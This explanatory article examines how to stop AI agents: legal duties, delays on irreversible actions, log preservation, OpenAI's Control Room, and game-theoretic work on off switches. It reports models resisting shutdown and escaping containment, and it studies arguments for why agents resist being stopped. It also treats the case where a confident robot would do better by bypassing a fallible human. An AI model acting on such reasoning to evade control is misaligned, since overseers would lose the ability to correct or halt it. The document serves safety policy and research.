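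The law does little to make firms act together when a stop involves several of them. None of the AI laws in force that Perez surveyed provides for a halt at several sites at once or covers the servers, chips or electricity supply a deployment runs on. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, but not on what they owe each other when someone has to stop the system. Voluntary cooperation can work. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers jointly contained Conficker, a computer worm that spread from late 2008, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would require each agent to have an interruption plan before deployment, binding on every firm whose help would be needed to stop it.

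### Actions that outlast the halt

Stopping an agent can't recall an email it has already sent, so Perez proposes a legally required delay between an agent's instruction and any effect that nobody can reverse. Banks would hold transfers before settling them, storage services would keep deleted files recoverable, and messaging services would hold messages before sending them. With a half-hour hold on orders, the furniture maker's manager could have cancelled the last six, and with an hour's hold she could have cancelled all 12. The hold has to be longer than it takes someone to notice a mistake, so a firm that checks on its agent once a day would need to hold orders for a day.

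That would be intolerable for many tasks, and dangerous for an agent that calls ambulances. Perez would delay only actions whose potential harm justifies it. He would also have institutions keep offline copies of essential records, since stopping an agent does not restore what it has deleted.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require firms to have a control that cancels all their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. A stop for a purchasing agent could likewise cancel every order that a supplier has not yet shipped, along with anything set to repeat. This requires an accurate list of what the agent has asked other systems to do, so a good event record helps the manager deal with outstanding requests right away and investigators later.

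### Stopping an agent without losing the record

Cutting the power may corrupt or destroy the logs an investigator needs to reconstruct what happened, as Perez notes, while leaving the agent's outside effects untouched. The requirements to stop quickly and to keep a record can therefore conflict.

A power cut can erase any part of an agent's log that has not yet been copied off its server. If the program copies its log to separate storage every 30 seconds and takes an action every two seconds, investigators can lose the record of 15 actions. They lose none if the program has to store each entry elsewhere before it acts. The extra wait might be a few hundredths of a second, which hardly matters to an agent that needs two seconds for each step but would matter a great deal to software that makes 1,500 trades a second.

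An administrator can often save evidence that never reaches a log by pausing a rented server and copying its memory before shutting it down. For the furniture maker, the sensible order would be to cut the agent's access to email and ordering, copy the server's memory, and then switch the server off. If the agent controlled an overheating oven, the administrator should not delay the stop to copy the memory.

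H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would address part of this problem by requiring that the model and its operating data be preserved after an order. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents the preserved records as a way to learn from failures. Investigators could rerun the preserved model to see whether the failure recurs.

But the duty begins only with the order, so it would not protect data lost when someone shut the agent down an hour earlier. It would also apply to large AI companies but not to a small firm that uses their models, although the small firm's server may hold the only record of what the agent read and did. A company under this duty would be keeping a working copy of the model that caused the harm, so it would need to guard that copy closely. Perez found one comparable duty already in force, in China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots,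 which require a provider that limits or stops its service because of a major security threat to store the relevant records.

A better rule would require anyone running an agent that can spend money, delete data or control equipment to record each action, before it takes effect, in a place the agent can't alter. The person ordering a stop would then have little reason to hesitate for fear of losing evidence.

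### What developers can stop today

The most detailed public account of a working stop for AI models comes from OpenAI, which introduced a system named Control Room in November 2026. The company can now cut off a research job's access to its models within 35 seconds of an order. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the steps. A job first obtains an identification number from Control Room. It sends that number with each request to the software running the model, which checks whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, the job no longer has permission, and the model produces nothing more for it. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request, on the same principle as the 1873 mill circuit.

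OpenAI placed the check at the model's servers because researchers write their own job code and change it often, while nearly all requests for output pass through a few standard routes. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the stop therefore works even if the experiment's code is faulty. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the research program may keep running after the stop but can get no more output from the model. In the furniture maker's case, this kind of stop would leave the eight emails in the queue.

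The 35-second delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to cut the delay to zero. Control Room covers only research. For models it sells to the public, OpenAI uses separate tools that take down a whole deployment.

Stopping time is measured from when the order arrives, but the delay before the order can be much longer. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to consult an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and the staff were unsure whether to stop it. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room would have removed the technical failure, but a faster switch doesn't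 shorten the time people take to decide whether to use it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI then paused some work with its most capable models.

Even an automatic stop order may come too late. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 per cent of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step took five seconds, the warning would come about 18 seconds ahead, and a stop that needed 35 seconds would miss the violation. It would be better for the monitor to block the agent's next action at the tool connection. OpenAI already does something similar for long-running sessions, where a monitor can pause the model and let the user decide whether it should continue.

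OpenAI uses containment as well as a stop. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains its most capable models with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, while teams of its strongest models try to break out. If containment holds, the models can't place outside orders or send emails that a stop would miss. A purchasing agent can't work that way, because its job requires contact with the outside world.

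OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or said how often it has used the system, according to CIOL. Regulators may soon ask for such results. On 18 September 2026, California's governor issued an executive order seeking recommendations on emergency shutdown for the most advanced models, with independent and continuing checks that it works, Financial Express reported. A useful test would be to give an agent a queue of harmless actions, order a halt at a random moment, and count how many still took effect.

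### Why an agent might resist

These controls would be enough if agents never worked against them. Models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests, and OpenAI's agents evaded their containment in July 2026. Perez cautions that nobody knows how common this behaviour is in ordinary use.

In theory, a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down, even if its designers gave it no instinct for survival, because it can't finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person, who either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is not sure what that is.

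Suppose the robot estimates that its proposed action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits for a person who always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the person's decision tells the robot something it did not know. Now suppose the person decides wrongly with probability *e*. She then approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, and waiting is worth

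0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This exceeds 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If a robot thought the person was wrong more often than that, it would estimate that bypassing the switch served her better.

When the possible gains and losses are equal, a robot that expects to be right more often than not should wait for a person's decision only while that person's error rate is below its own.

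| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting pays while the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot therefore has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by leaving its switch alone if the person always decides correctly, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. But a robot that is certain of the answer has reason to wait only if the person never errs. Larger possible losses give a robot more reason to wait. If the robot that is 95 per cent sure would lose 100 by being wrong instead of 10, acting at once is worth only 4.5, and waiting is better unless the person errs more than about a third of the time.

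Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a robot could wrongly put a competent adult in the same category.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to people who err more in one direction than the other:

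value of waiting = P(good) × P(approves if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(approves if bad) × average loss

Suppose a robot's proposed action has a 0.6 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.4 chance of losing 10. If its supervisor has stopped paying attention and approves every proposal, waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting without her. If waiting also takes time, the robot would do better not to ask. Inattention thus weakens both the stop itself and an agent's incentive to accept it.

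Learning a person's preferences can also weaken a robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person with limited judgment and shows that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. In the paper's example, a robot learns from a cook's choices how much butter she likes in a risotto, and after 30 choices its estimate ranks the amounts as she would. A robot that predicts her this well gains little from her veto, and it may do worse by allowing one if she sometimes presses the wrong button.

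The game is also hard to apply to present agents. It assumes that the person knows whether the action is good, but the furniture maker's manager might not know whether the firm needed the oak. The developer would also have to build an agent whose uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that an overconfident agent or an irrational person weakens the result. It also cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people err, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys literally. The game shows what a well-designed agent would do, but it can't be used to check whether a particular agent has that design.

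### Agents that learn from interruptions, and agents that plan around them

The off-switch game concerns a single decision. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied what repeated interruptions teach agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a trip along the high street and 6 for a trip along a back street, but staff halt half of its high street trips, and the halted trips earn nothing. Its high street trips average 5 points, so it learns to prefer the back street, which staff did not intend. If it could disable the remote stop, it might learn to do that instead. Orseau and Armstrong also showed, as Perez recounts, that an agent can learn to seek interruptions.

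"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it learns in the long run. Some learning methods already have this property, while others need changes first. Q-learning has it because it scores an action by the best move that could follow, not the move that actually follows, so a forced stop need not lower the score.

This result is useful for training robots with a stop button, but its scope is limited. An agent that treats interruptions neutrally has no reason to keep its stop working, so it could still break the stop by accident. The result also covers only what an agent learns from past stops. An agent that has read about off switches could plan around one that nobody has ever pressed.

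The philosopher Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about agents that plan. They show that agents meeting some seemingly modest conditions, roughly that they have consistent preferences and care how their tasks turn out, will often try to stop somebody from pressing the shutdown button, or to make somebody press it, even when they lose something by doing so. They also show that the problem is worse in more patient agents.

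Suppose two agents each gain 1 point for every day they run. The first values each day at 90 per cent of the day before, so its future is worth 10 points and it would give up to 10 points to block the stop button. The second values each day at 99 per cent of the day before, so its future is worth 100 points and it would give up to 100. A developer could try to get the agents to accept a shutdown by awarding 50 points for it. The second agent would still block the button, and the first would try to get somebody to press it. An agent is indifferent only when the award exactly matches the value of carrying on, and the developer would have to keep adjusting the award as the agent's prospects changed.

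Theorems of this kind do not show that every agent will resist being stopped. Language models often have inconsistent preferences, so they may not meet Thornley's conditions, though training them to pursue long tasks reliably may bring them closer. He also leaves open whether, in practice, an agent would lose more than it gains by interfering with the button. Designers could also relax one of the conditions, for instance by building an agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one.

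Two other proposals would change what the agent values. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that no ordinary penalty can rule out evading shutdown. An agent facing a 1,000-point penalty would still evade shutdown for a task worth 2,000 points. Obedience would have to rank above every other goal, however much those goals were worth. But such an agent might abandon useful work to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of disobeying. Perez notes that the scheme also works only if the surrounding systems can reach a safe state after the stop.

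Vincent Conitzer suggests building an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. An agent too weak to achieve this would do useful work instead, while one strong enough to escape its controls would shut itself down. This would protect people only if developers then stopped building stronger systems, which nobody can guarantee.

### Putting the stop out of the agent's reach

All of these designs depend on properties inside the agent, such as well-judged uncertainty or the right ranking of goals, that a regulator can't yet verify in a large language model. Telling the model to accept shutdown doesn't solve this, because the instruction is only one more piece of text that influences its output. The law should therefore require controls that work whatever the agent's incentives are. Such controls also bear on the question Thornley leaves open, because an agent has less to gain from trying to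 reach a switch when the switch is harder to reach.

The furniture maker could build something fairly close to a single stop button. It could keep the passwords for email and ordering in a separate program, called a gateway, and give the agent none. The agent would send each request to the gateway, which would record it, hold any large order for an hour, and check that the manager's permission was still in force. The manager could withdraw her permission with one click, and it would lapse overnight unless she renewed it. The gateway's record could also show her which orders to cancel.

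This arrangement works only if the agent has no other way out. An agent that can write and run its own code on a computer with internet access may find one, as the OpenAI agents did in July, so the firm would have to block every other network connection from the agent's server. Whoever controls the gateway would hold all the agent's passwords, so the gateway would need better security than the agent. Cutting off requests by default is reasonable for a firm buying timber, but a hospital would first need staff or backup equipment ready to take over.

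Different firms would have to supply different parts of such a control. The deployer can keep passwords, records and permissions away from the agent. The AI company can make sure it can cut off one customer's agent without withdrawing the model from everyone, which Anthropic had to do in June 2026. The cloud company can offer a way to freeze a server and preserve its memory. A regulator could test the whole arrangement by giving a capable model the job of sending a single email after the manager has withdrawn her permission.
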